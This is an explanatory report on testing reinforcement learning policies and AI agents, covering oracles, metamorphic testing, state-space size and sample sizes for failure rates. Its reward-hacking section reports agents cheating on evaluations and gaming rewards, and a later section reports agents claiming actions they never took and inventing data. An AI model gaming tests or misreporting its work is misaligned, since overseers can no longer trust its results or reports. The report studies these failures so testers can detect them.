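# Testing and evaluating reinforcement learning policies in adversarial or changing environments

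## What is a reinforcement learning policy, and what does it mean to test one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of choices. Training produces a policy, a rule that chooses the next action based on what the system can currently observe. The rule is usually a neural network, a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, and reading those numbers rarely shows what the system will do in a given situation. Such policies play chess and Go as well as the best human players. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) also lists vehicle navigation, robot motion control, power management, electronic warfare and automated defensive weapons among their uses.

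To test a policy is to put it in chosen situations, let it act, and decide whether what happened was acceptable.

### A drone with six units of charge

Suppose a delivery drone must reach a landing pad before its battery runs out. The state is everything about the drone and its surroundings that affects what happens next, which in this example is the square it is over and the charge it has left. The set of all possible states is the state space. An action is one of the moves available to the drone, and a transition is the step from one state to the next. Transitions are partly random, because a gust may hold the drone in place while the move still uses charge. Each step also has a reward, which is a score chosen by the designers. The probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and reward $r$ is written $p(s', r \mid s, a)$. An episode is one complete flight, and its trajectory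 is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish.

The return is the total reward over the episode, often with later rewards counted for less. A policy $\pi$ gives a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action in each state, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, $T$ is its last step, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all flights the policy could produce, weighted by probability. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so discounting favours policies that earn rewards sooner. When the length of the task is fixed, $\gamma$ can be 1, as it is below.

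Suppose the drone has six units of charge, each move uses one, and there are two routes to the pad. The direct route is four squares long, but on each move there is a one-in-ten chance that a gust holds the drone in place. The sheltered route is six squares long and has no wind. Landing earns ten points and each move loses one. With a policy that always takes the sheltered route, the drone lands every time, for a return of 4. With a policy that always takes the direct route, it lands after four moves in 66% of flights, five in 26% and six in 6.6%, for returns of 6, 5 and 4. In the remaining 1.6%, three or more gusts hold it back and the battery runs out before it reaches the pad, for a return of −6. The direct policy's expected return is about 5.4.

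So training that maximises $J$ will favour the direct route, which loses a drone about once in 63 flights. The designers could subtract points for a lost drone, but they would have to subtract about 89 more points, nearly nine times the reward for landing, before the sheltered route scored higher. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning in *Gimitest* about a simulated spaceship, where a reward that puts too much weight on landing fast can produce a policy that hits the ground at speed. A high return is therefore poor evidence that a policy meets a safety requirement, so the tester needs the failure rate, which is 1.6% here.

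That figure does not belong to the policy alone. The probability of a trajectory is a product,

$$p(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

and only the $\pi$ factors come from the policy. The term $p_0$ describes where flights begin, and the last factor describes how the world responds. If the chance of a gust rises from 10% to 20%, the direct-route policy fails in 9.9% of flights instead of 1.6%, although nothing in the policy has changed.

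### What the policy sees, and who else is acting

The little drone knows its exact state, but a real one has only partial observation: a position estimate with some error, a voltage reading that roughly indicates its remaining charge, and no information about the wind around the next building. In Murphy's maze example, a camera image of a door could come from many different places, each requiring a different action. A policy that uses only the current image cannot choose correctly in all of them, so many policies also keep some memory of what came before. Partial observation also gives testers another source of failure to check, because a broken sensor or an attacker can alter the observation without changing the world. In one of Gross and colleagues' spaceship examples, a false altitude reading makes the policy fire its thrusters too late.

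If a second drone with a different owner is heading for the same pad, the next state depends on both drones' actions. Each drone has its own reward, and the first drone's expected return becomes $J_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, a function of both policies. This is a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that such a game has no single optimal policy, because the best reply for one party depends on what the others are doing.

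Engineers often deal with this by treating the other party as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states that this is valid exactly when the other agents' policies are fixed, so it fails when they are learning. If the second drone runs a fixed program, a tester can include its behavior in the transition probabilities and test as before. But if its owner watches the first drone fly and then retrains the second, last month's failure rate applies only to the old opponent. A policy's exploitability is how much an opponent gains by tailoring itself to that policy, and researchers have studied it mostly in games.

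### Why a classifier is easier to test

Most familiar methods for testing machine learning come from supervised learning, where a model learns from examples labeled with the right answer. To test an image classifier, people collect and label photographs it did not train on, then count how often the model's answer matches the label. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, a classifier has a known correct output for every input, whereas a policy's individual choices can be judged only at the end of the task, by how well the policy achieved its goal.

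Another difference is that the drone's moves decide which states it will meet, whereas a classifier's answer to one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. One poor early move can take the drone to a state that no tester thought to include. Two policies that start from the same square may soon face quite different problems, so a list of states that tested the first thoroughly may include few of the states the second meets.

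### Test cases, oracles and pass criteria

Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, give definitions compact enough to use throughout. A test case is a pair, and the oracle is a function of the test case and the policy:

$$x = (s_0, \text{key}), \qquad \text{exec}(x, \pi) = \tau, \qquad O(x, \pi) = TC(\text{exec}(x, \pi)) \in \{0, 1\}$$

The starting state is $s_0$. The key is a random seed, a number that determines the outcome of every chance event in the simulator in advance. Running policy $\pi$ on the test case produces a trajectory $\tau$, and the testing criterion $TC$ maps that trajectory to 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure. The oracle $O$ is the whole procedure, from running the test to the verdict. A policy that sometimes chooses at random would still give varying results on the same test case, so Betten and colleagues have it always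 take its most likely action.

This makes failures repeatable, but it also changes what a count of failures means. For the drone, the key determines which of the six moves a gust would block on the exposed route. Of the 64 possible patterns, 42 contain three or more gusts, so the direct-route policy fails in about 66% of possible test cases but only 1.6% of actual flights. These figures differ by a factor of about forty because the first counts every pattern equally, while the second weights each pattern by how often the wind produces it.

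A starting state and a seed are enough to define a test case when the simulator never changes and no one else is acting. In adversarial or changing conditions, a test case must also specify the environment's settings, such as wind strength or the weight of the parcel, and the policy of any opponent. Gross and colleagues built the open-source tool Gimitest partly to make such changes convenient. It wraps around an existing simulator and lets a tester alter the starting conditions, the physics or the observations for one or more agents.

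Some test cases are useless because no policy could pass them. For example, a drone four squares from the pad with three units of charge will fail whatever it does. Betten and colleagues call a test case solvable if some policy can pass it. To confirm that cases are solvable, they run a set of strong policies and keep only the cases that at least one of them passes. In their trials on four small Atari-style games, they could confirm between about 40% and 90% of the generated cases, depending on the game and on how they generated the cases. They suspect that many of the others were unsolvable, but a case that every policy in the set fails may just be very hard.

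An oracle can also report more than pass or fail. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) separates pass-fail tests, which map a trajectory to 0 or 1, from indicative tests, which map it to a number. For example, a pass-fail test could check whether a drone landed, while an indicative test could measure how much charge it had left, which distinguishes a comfortable landing from one where the battery nearly ran out.

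The pass criterion turns many results into one decision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common form, in which the tester runs the task $N$ times and requires the share of successes to reach a threshold:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{success}_i] \geq \text{threshold}$$

It suggests 10 to 50 runs, with a threshold of 0.8 for a task that should succeed 90% of the time and 1.0 where safety is at stake. A policy that sometimes fails can still meet the 1.0 threshold. The direct-route drone, for example, has about a 45% chance of completing 50 independent flights without a failure. The runs must use different seeds, because repeating one fully fixed test case 50 times amounts to a single observation.

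### Four names for testing

Engineers classify testing by what it checks. *Software Testing and Analysis* (Pezzè and Young, 2008) describes verification as checking that two descriptions agree, for instance that the drone's software matches its specification. Validation compares a specification or a finished system with what people need. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical requirements while engineers are still building it. Operational testing checks whether the kind of people who will use the system can accomplish the mission with it under realistic conditions.

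"Validation" also has a second meaning, which matters because learned policies are so often tested in simulation. The Department of Defense guidebook uses the word for checking how accurately the simulator represents the real world for the purpose at hand. If a simulator models wind incorrectly, passing every test in it is little evidence that a drone will fly well in real wind.

The US Air Force has traditionally run developmental and operational testing as separate, consecutive phases. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the Department of the Air Force, found that this arrangement had served most weapon systems well for 70 years but does not work for AI. Deployed models will encounter conditions absent from their training data, and developers retrain them in response, so testing has to continue after deployment.

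### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a policy both as the object that training optimises and as the mechanism that produces actions in use. Training no longer changes a frozen policy, so the deployed policy is the same one that was tested, and the test results at least apply to the right policy.

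A system that keeps learning loses that guarantee with its first update. Some developers accept this for better performance. The position paper *Position* (2026) argues that fixing a policy sacrifices performance wherever the environment is too complex to describe in advance and feedback keeps arriving after deployment. It cites Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool whose developers update it every one and a half to two hours. It argues that evaluation must become continual too, as at the ride-hailing company Lyft, which alternates between policies in live service to measure the effect of each.

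*Physical AI* (2026) describes a staged arrangement for robots that lies between these two. Developers log what happens in use, update the policy offline, validate the new version and release it through a gate. Each release is a frozen policy, and the hard part is deciding when to admit the next one. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) sets out a rule for this. The candidate must beat the current policy by a set margin, and on earlier tasks it may fall below stored older versions by no more than a small tolerance. The choice of older version matters a good deal. If success on a task goes from 30% to 90% and then down to 26%, the latest policy is still within five points of the first, so comparing it with the first alone would miss nearly all of the loss. Developers should therefore move the reference up once a better version has been validated. Every new candidate is also another chance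 to admit a bad one by luck, so the rule requires stronger evidence as attempts accumulate, and it can end up admitting no candidates even when it is valid.

Freezing the policy stops it from changing during the test, but three difficulties remain. First, each flight produces a single result, and the tester can't tell from it which moves helped or hurt. Second, the toy drone had only 64 wind patterns to check, but a real drone can meet more situations than anyone could ever run. Third, the weather, the pad and the behavior of the other drone's owner may change after the test.

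## Why is a single decision hard to judge when only the outcome is scored?

As the Department of Defense guidebook points out, testers can judge a policy's choices only at the end of the task. By then, the result reflects the combined effects of every choice and luck. Working out how much each choice contributed is called the credit assignment problem.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a decision was right, as the drone with six units of charge shows. If its operator cares most about never losing a drone, the sheltered route is the right choice. But a drone that takes the direct route still lands in 98.4% of flights, so the wrong choice nearly always looks fine. If the operator cares about expected return instead, the direct route is right, with 5.4 points against 4 for the sheltered route, but it still loses the drone in about one flight in 63.

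What the tester wants is an average over luck. Researchers write $Q^\pi(s,a)$ for the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ for the expected return when the policy makes that choice too. The difference is the action's advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

For a policy that takes the direct route, switching to the sheltered route has an advantage of about −1.4. An episode gives one noisy sample of $Q$ for each action the policy took and none for the actions it did not take.

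### How many replays does one decision need?

A tester with a good simulator can estimate $Q$ by brute force: return the simulator to the state in question, force one action, let the policy play on to the end, and repeat with new random seeds. Then do the same for the other action. Suppose one action really wins 52% of the time and the other 50%. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of continuations for each:

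$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[\,0.52 \times 0.48 + 0.50 \times 0.50\,\right]}{(0.52-0.50)^2} \approx 9{,}800$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Detecting a two-point difference then takes about 19,600 continuations for a single decision with two options, and nearly two million for a game with a hundred such decisions. Large mistakes take far fewer continuations to detect. For example, distinguishing a 60% win rate from a 50% one takes about 385 per option. But a policy that makes many two-point mistakes can still lose a lot of games.

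Using the same seeds for both actions can reduce the number of runs needed to compare them. If the two actions lead to different results on only 4% of seeds, about 780 matched pairs are enough to detect the two-point gap. The reduction is smaller when the continuations diverge, because the same random numbers then apply to different events.

Even a perfect estimate of $Q^\pi$ depends on how well the policy under test plays after the decision. In chess, a queen sacrifice may win only if the player knows the follow-up. A low score for the sacrifice may therefore come from a mistake several moves later.

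### Is the reward the right measure of performance?

The Department of Defense guidebook calls the reward function the natural metric for a reinforcement learning policy, on the grounds that any better metric would also make a better reward. This argument has some merit, since if a tester finds that the reward ranks policies wrongly, the developers should usually change the reward.

But some good measures are impractical for training. An expert may need an hour to review one flight log, while training may need millions of scores. A measure that developers leave out of training is also valuable for evaluation because the policy has had no chance to exploit it.

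Reward hacking is a stronger objection to scoring only the outcome. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as models converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case in the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. DeepMind (2020) explains that the goal was to finish the race quickly, but the boat also earned points for hitting green blocks along the track. The best policy under that reward was to go in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly, and a tester who looked only at the score would have passed it.

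DeepMind notes that such bonuses can change the best policy unless they are potential-based. For a potential-based bonus, the designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, such as progress along the track, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. With $\gamma = 1$, a boat that circles back to where it started receives a total bonus of zero.

That repair works for added bonuses, but it doesn't fix a main reward that describes the goal badly. For this wider problem, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* defines two rewards as unhackable if a policy change that raises the expected return under one never lowers it under the other. It proves that when every randomised policy is available, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives no guidance. But useful unhackable pairs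 always exist when the set of policies is finite. So a reward might rank three release candidates correctly and still have pushed the training that produced them toward worse policies.

MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a recent case at OpenAI in which a reward model, a network that scores outputs during training, gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention creatures, a seemingly harmless habit that raised their scores. Their outputs then went into the fine-tuning of new models, and several models ended up fixated on creatures.

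Language models also exploit the tests themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in its *June 2026 Progress Report* that on tasks that take people more than eight hours, agents hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in at least 16% of the runs that appeared to succeed. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations and warns in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that a completed task may therefore not demonstrate the capability it was meant to measure. Asking models to work honestly does not reliably prevent cheating. In a 2025 METR test that MIRI cites, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods the designer likely intended.

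In its guidebook, the Department of Defense makes detecting and diagnosing reward hacking a key function of developmental testing. It compares the problem to an office that rewards workers for the number of forms they process and gets sloppy forms. Testers can recognise when a policy scores well without achieving the intended result only if they measure that result separately, so following the guidebook requires a metric other than the reward.

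### What can stand in for the right answer?

Counting crashes is easy, but some crashes are nobody's fault. Working out which ones the policy could have avoided is a form of what software testers call the oracle problem, the lack of a reliable way to tell correct behavior from incorrect. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, define a fault by comparison with the best possible policy. Let $P_\varphi(\pi, s)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ fails from state $s$, and $P^*_\varphi(s)$ the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve from there. The policy has a bug at $s$ when

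$$P_\varphi(\pi, s) > P^*_\varphi(s).$$

Finding $P^*_\varphi$ means solving the task optimally, which is impractical when the state space is large. In a small environment with a complete formal model, a program called a model checker can compute the exact values of states and actions. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) uses those values to grade a language model's explanations of a policy's decisions. When the environment is too large or has no such model, testers use partial oracles, which catch some bad decisions even when the best decision is unknown.

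**Safety rules** are conditions that must hold at every step. The tester checks the whole trajectory against them, which can expose a near miss in a flight that landed safely. For the drone, one rule could be that its charge must never fall below the number of squares left to the pad. A flight on the direct route breaks this rule at the third gust, when landing becomes impossible, but the choice of route created the risk several moves earlier. A stricter rule that requires one spare unit of charge gives a warning at the second gust, and 8.1% of direct flights break it. However, every flight on the sheltered route also breaks it, because those flights start with no spare charge, even though they never need any. Safety rules also miss choices that are legal but poor, and someone has to think of each rule in advance.

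**Metamorphic relations.** Metamorphic testing compares runs with each other instead of with a right answer. Gross and colleagues write a metamorphic relation for a program $P$ and inputs $x$ and $y$ as

$$r_i(x, y) \implies r_o(P(x), P(y)),$$

meaning that when two inputs are related in a certain way, their outputs must be too. A violation shows that the program is wrong, but satisfying the relation does not show that it is right. The Department of Defense guidebook describes two versions, one in which the output should change in a known way and one in which it should not change at all. For example, a driving policy might have to slow down by 25% in rain. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a related method for driving networks, in which a learned model adds rain or snow to camera images and the tester looks for inconsistent behavior.

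The trouble with a rule like the one about rain is that somebody must already know how the right action should change. Eniser and colleagues need only know which of two situations is easier. They call state $t$ a relaxation of state $s$ if any policy that succeeds from $s$ can be adapted to succeed from $t$ under the same chance events. A drone with seven units of charge, for instance, can do anything it could have done with six. If the policy fails more often from the easier state, then

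$$P_\varphi(\pi, t) > P_\varphi(\pi, s) \geq P^*_\varphi(s) \geq P^*_\varphi(t).$$

The tester observed the first inequality. The second holds because no policy can beat the best one, and the third because $t$ is easier. The two ends of the chain match the definition of a bug, so the tester has proved, without finding the best policy, that some failures from $t$ were avoidable. In practice, the tester estimates the failure probabilities from repeated runs, 50 at a time in these experiments, so these estimates have sampling error.

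Eniser and colleagues tried this on three simulated tasks. They made states easier by removing a car ahead of the policy's own car in a highway game, lowering the ground in a lunar lander game, and smoothing the terrain for a two-legged walking robot. They also made the opposite changes to check whether the policy would succeed in a harder state. The changes had to be small because a policy that succeeds in one state will rarely fail in a much easier one.

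The highway game was simple enough to compute a perfect oracle, which found 588.7 bugs on average over eight runs. The metamorphic oracle found 553.2 of them, or 94%. With one fixed random seed per state, the metamorphic oracle found 71.2 of 79.8 avoidable failures, while a simple rule against changing the decision in an easier state found 40.3. In the lunar lander game, a search for alternative solutions showed that at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable, so counting every crash as a bad decision would have at least doubled the apparent number of faults.

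A major limitation of the method is that it cannot detect a policy that fails equally often on the hard and easy versions, because such a policy breaks no relation. It also identifies only a state from which the policy could have done better. Eniser and colleagues leave finding the action that went wrong to future work. Their fixed-seed version can also flag a sound decision as faulty, since an action that fails under one set of chance events may be the best choice across all of them.

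They designed their relaxations by hand. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, derived them automatically for classical planning, where the effects of each action are certain and the tester has a complete model. Their oracles found bugs much faster than existing oracles that search for a better plan, and combining the two kinds almost always worked best.

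Differential testing runs two systems on the same input and investigates where they disagree. For policies, the second system can be a slower, stronger planner or another policy. If it reaches a better result from the same state, the first policy did not act optimally from that state. In a random environment, the comparison has to use average results, because a single better result may be luck.

*Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) compares a policy with other versions of it produced during its own training, which take almost no extra work to obtain. An earlier version that never reaches the goal can still help if it handles one part of the task better, so the method can switch between policies partway through the task. On its own, the method was competitive with the best existing oracles for planning, and combining it with them gave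 the best results in the experiments.

The comparison misses any mistake that both policies make, and policies from the same training run can easily share mistakes. Using a stronger planner reduces that risk, but the accuracy of its world model limits the quality of its plans. Disagreement alone doesn't show that either choice is wrong, because two different actions can be equally good.

**The policy's own value estimates.** Many training methods also produce a network that estimates $V^\pi(s)$, the return the policy can expect from each state. A tester can look for steps where the estimate drops sharply, using

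$$\delta = r + \gamma \hat{V}(s') - \hat{V}(s),$$

where $\hat{V}$ is the estimate. This costs almost nothing and points to a particular step. For the drone it is possible to work out the exact values by hand. On the first move of the direct route, $\delta$ is about +0.17 if the air is still and −1.57 if a gust holds the drone in place. The action is the same in both cases, so the drop measures bad luck. Averaging over possible gusts removes the luck, but that requires a model of the wind or many repetitions.

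In practice, value estimates are also imperfect, and they come from the same training as the policy. If training never visited a dangerous region, the policy may enter it while the estimate stays high. The estimate is therefore more useful for choosing which decisions to examine than for judging whether they were right.

All four methods can guide the automated searches for failures described later in the report, but none detects every bad decision. Second policies and value estimates can repeat errors from the tested policy's training that a person writing a safety rule might avoid.

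### Why do mission results not explain a fault?

A developer who finds a bad outcome also needs to know what to fix. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a report for the US nonprofit research organisation the Institute for Defense Analyses, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argue that mission results alone cannot show what needs repair. They divide a machine's decision into perceiving what is there, reasoning about what it means and selecting a course of action. A fault at any stage can produce the same failed mission.

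Sparrow and colleagues' main example is the Uber test vehicle that struck and killed a pedestrian in 2018. The investigation was unfinished when they wrote, so they could offer only possible explanations. The system might have made an error of perception, either mistaking the pedestrian for something harmless such as a plastic bag or misjudging where the pedestrian was relative to the road. It might have made an error of reasoning, predicting that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time. Or it might have detected the danger but left the response to the safety driver, because the designers had judged automatic braking too prone to false alarms. Each explanation calls for a different repair, but they can't be told apart from the collision alone.

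The last possibility would be a design trade-off. Sparrow and colleagues describe a similar one in Tesla's driver-assistance system, which was in use when cars hit stationary fire trucks in two incidents. The system's radar gave many false alarms for stationary objects, so the designers had it ignore those objects and relied on the driver instead. Sparrow and colleagues therefore want testers to distinguish between problems that developers can fix, problems they can reduce only by making something else worse, and problems that users will have to live with.

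Telling these apart requires a record of what the machine sensed, how its internal picture of the world changed and which options it considered. Designers have to build in this instrumentation early. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends keeping it after deployment, despite the extra weight, power or cooling it may need, because retraining changes a model's performance in ways nobody can reliably predict. The guidebook also warns that a model can pass a small set of tests by chance, so testers need evidence that it chose for the right reasons.

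The argument has a practical limit for learned policies, because one network may turn camera images directly into steering commands. Sparrow and colleagues acknowledge that perception, reasoning and selection cannot always be cleanly separated. Mission results also remain useful for the narrower purpose of estimating a failure rate under the tested conditions, given enough independent runs, even if nobody can explain any of the failures.

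### What happens when someone checks the steps?

Language-model agents carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, searching databases and sending messages. Their trajectories are unusually easy for testers to read, but many benchmarks grade only the final state. Two studies from 2026 reviewed the steps of runs that had passed.

In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied agents fixing bugs in real software, where a run passes if the final code passes a set of tests. For each task, they merged several successful runs into a map of known good approaches. They then scored other runs on how well each run matched this map and whether it moved sensibly from exploring the code to changing it and checking the result. Of 1,136 passing runs by eight models, they rated 20.2% as ideal, 69.1% as solid and 10.7% as "Lucky Passes".

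The lucky share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked third by pass rate but sixth by the quality of its passing runs, while GPT-4o moved from eighth to third. GPT-4o solved far fewer tasks, so ranking third on quality does not make it the third-best agent.

A low score does not always mean that the outcome grade was wrong. Of the 122 lucky runs, 15 had taken a different but valid approach, and 42 had reached a correct fix through wasteful trial and error. The most worrying were 41 runs whose passes were misleading, because gaps in the tests had let incomplete fixes through. The score is also a rough guide. When Sahoo and colleagues used a version of it to separate passing runs from failing ones, it ranked a random passing run above a random failing one about 77% of the time.

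A customer service agent can break rules even when the final database is correct. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) studied three models on τ-bench, which simulates airline and retail customers. They accepted a success only if the agent also followed company policy, described that policy correctly, reported data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. Between 27% and 78% of the original successes failed at least one of these conditions.

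| Model, retail tasks | Success by final result | Success with all six conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% |

Mistral and Kimi swap places in the ranking when the steps are graded as well as the outcome. Consistency scores also fell. GPT-5 passed all four attempts on 58% of retail tasks under the original grading, but on only 24% with the conditions added. GPT-5's errors included telling a customer it would do something and then not doing it. Mistral's included inventing flight details and miscalculating refunds.

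GPT-5 also judged whether runs met these conditions, including its own runs. To check its judgments, Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline successes that it had rejected, and agreed with 93.8% to 95.2% of the rejections, depending on the model. This is good evidence that most of the reported violations were real, but it gives no estimate of how many the judge missed. The grading also treats a misstated policy as severely as a forbidden refund, so the figures show how many successes were imperfect, but not how much harm they would have done.

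Their review also found faults in the benchmark. In some runs, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried out the action, but the benchmark could still record a success. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) proposes testing the grader before trusting its results. One check gives the grader an episode in which the agent accomplished nothing, and another gives it an episode in which the agent stated the required outputs without making the required changes. The paper tests such checks by deliberately adding defects to a grader, including one that makes it pass every run.

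## How many tests would be enough, and why can the state space not be covered?

Even with a perfect grader, a tester has to decide how many episodes to run, because almost any policy worth deploying is impossible to test in every possible situation.

### How large are state spaces?

Board games are the easiest case because their rules define exactly which positions are legal. The programmer John Tromp estimated that chess has about $4.8 \times 10^{44}$ legal positions. According to *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams without promotion* (Gourion, 2021), Tromp first derived an upper bound of $8.7 \times 10^{45}$, then generated a million random positions and checked which of them could arise in a real game.

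A Go board has 361 points, each of which is empty, black or white, so there are $3^{361}$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{172}$, possible arrangements (MathWorld, *Go*). An arrangement is legal if every connected group of stones has an empty point next to it. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, counted the legal ones exactly and got about $2.1 \times 10^{170}$, or 1.2% of the total. They avoided listing them by building up the board one point at a time and keeping only the information along the edge of the finished part, which let them count together all the partial boards that allow the same completions. Testers rarely have such a shortcut, because two states that look equivalent to a person may lead a neural network to different actions.

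Strategy video games are far larger. In StarCraft, players gather resources, build armies and fight on a map that they can only partly see. Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, considered a map of 128 by 128 squares with 400 units on it. Each unit can be on any of 16,384 squares, which gives

$$16{,}384^{400} \approx 10^{1685}$$

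states from the units' locations alone, without their health, their energy or what they are doing. This calculation treats every unit as different from every other. If all 400 were interchangeable, more than $10^{800}$ states would still remain. Size is also only part of the difficulty. The National Academies' *Emerging AI Technologies and Future T&E Implications* (2023) lists other ways in which such games are harder than chess or Go: players act simultaneously and in real time, they see only part of the situation, and their actions have partly random effects.

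Physical systems reach similar numbers with only a few variables. Describing a real drone's motion takes twelve numbers, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. Dividing each number's range into 100 bins gives $100^{12} = 10^{24}$ combinations. A simulator that visited a billion of them every second would need about 32 million years. Adding the second owner's drone, the wind in three directions and the remaining charge gives 28 variables and $10^{56}$ combinations, more than the number of legal chess positions.

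There are even more possible episodes than states, because each episode is a sequence of states. Ontañón and colleagues put the number of possible moves in chess at about 35 per turn and the length of a game at about 80 turns, which gives roughly $10^{123}$ possible games.

### Why is the raw count misleading?

A policy visits only some of these states. Gourion proved that fewer than $4 \times 10^{37}$ arrangements of chess pieces can arise without promoting a pawn, so nearly all of the $10^{44}$ legal positions require at least one promotion. Many real games have no promotions, and competent players would never reach most of the legal positions.

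The number of tests needed also depends on how much the policy's behavior varies between the states that testers try. A thermostat can measure infinitely many temperatures, but a few readings on either side of its threshold are enough to test it. Sparrow and colleagues put anti-lock brakes in the same class, because the brakes respond to a simple threshold on a well-understood sensor.

Let $m(s)$ be the drone's safety margin from starting state $s$, for instance the charge it has left on landing, with the chance events held fixed. Suppose an engineer can guarantee that the margin never changes by more than $L$ for each unit of distance between two states:

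$$|m(s) - m(s')| \leq L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

One test that passes with margin $m$ then also covers every state within distance $m/L$. If each test covers a tenth of each variable's range, ten tests are enough for one variable and a thousand for three, but twelve variables need $10^{12}$. Smoothness therefore makes full coverage practical only when few variables matter.

A learned policy may have no useful value of $L$. If a slightly different voltage reading makes the drone switch from the sheltered route to the direct one, its margin can jump, and tests on either side of the switch would not show where the switch happens.

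### How many episodes without a failure?

Random sampling avoids the problem of size, because the number of tests it needs depends on the failure rate and not on the number of states. Suppose each episode fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that $n$ episodes all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The tester wants this to be no more than a small number $\alpha$, so that a policy with a failure rate of $p$ or worse would be unlikely to pass:

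$$(1-p)^n \leq \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{p}$$

The approximation holds because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\ln 20$ is about 3, so the tester needs about $3/p$ episodes without a failure.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests a range of up to 50 test flights. If all 50 succeed, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 5.8%. With ten perfect flights, that bound is 26%. Showing a failure rate below one in a million takes about three million episodes without a failure, or 4.6 million for 99% confidence. At ten minutes each, three million episodes take 57 years on one machine, or three weeks in a simulator that runs a thousand times faster than real time.

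A good policy can fail this test. If its true failure rate is one in ten million, ten times better than required, it still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in three million episodes. A tester who decides in advance to allow one failure needs about 4.7 million episodes. If the developers change the policy after a failure, the count restarts from zero, because the earlier episodes tested a different policy.

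### Could cars simply drive enough miles?

The best-known use of this formula is by Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles are no worse, they would have to drive

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

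without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

That figure is a lower bound because it assumes that no one dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to estimate the fatality rate to within 20%, and how many to show that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers. The second calculation is for a test with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

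| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The estimate to within 20% takes so many miles because the cars must be driven until about 96 deaths have occurred. Smaller improvements take more miles to show. If the cars were 5% safer than people instead of 20%, showing it would take 215 billion miles.

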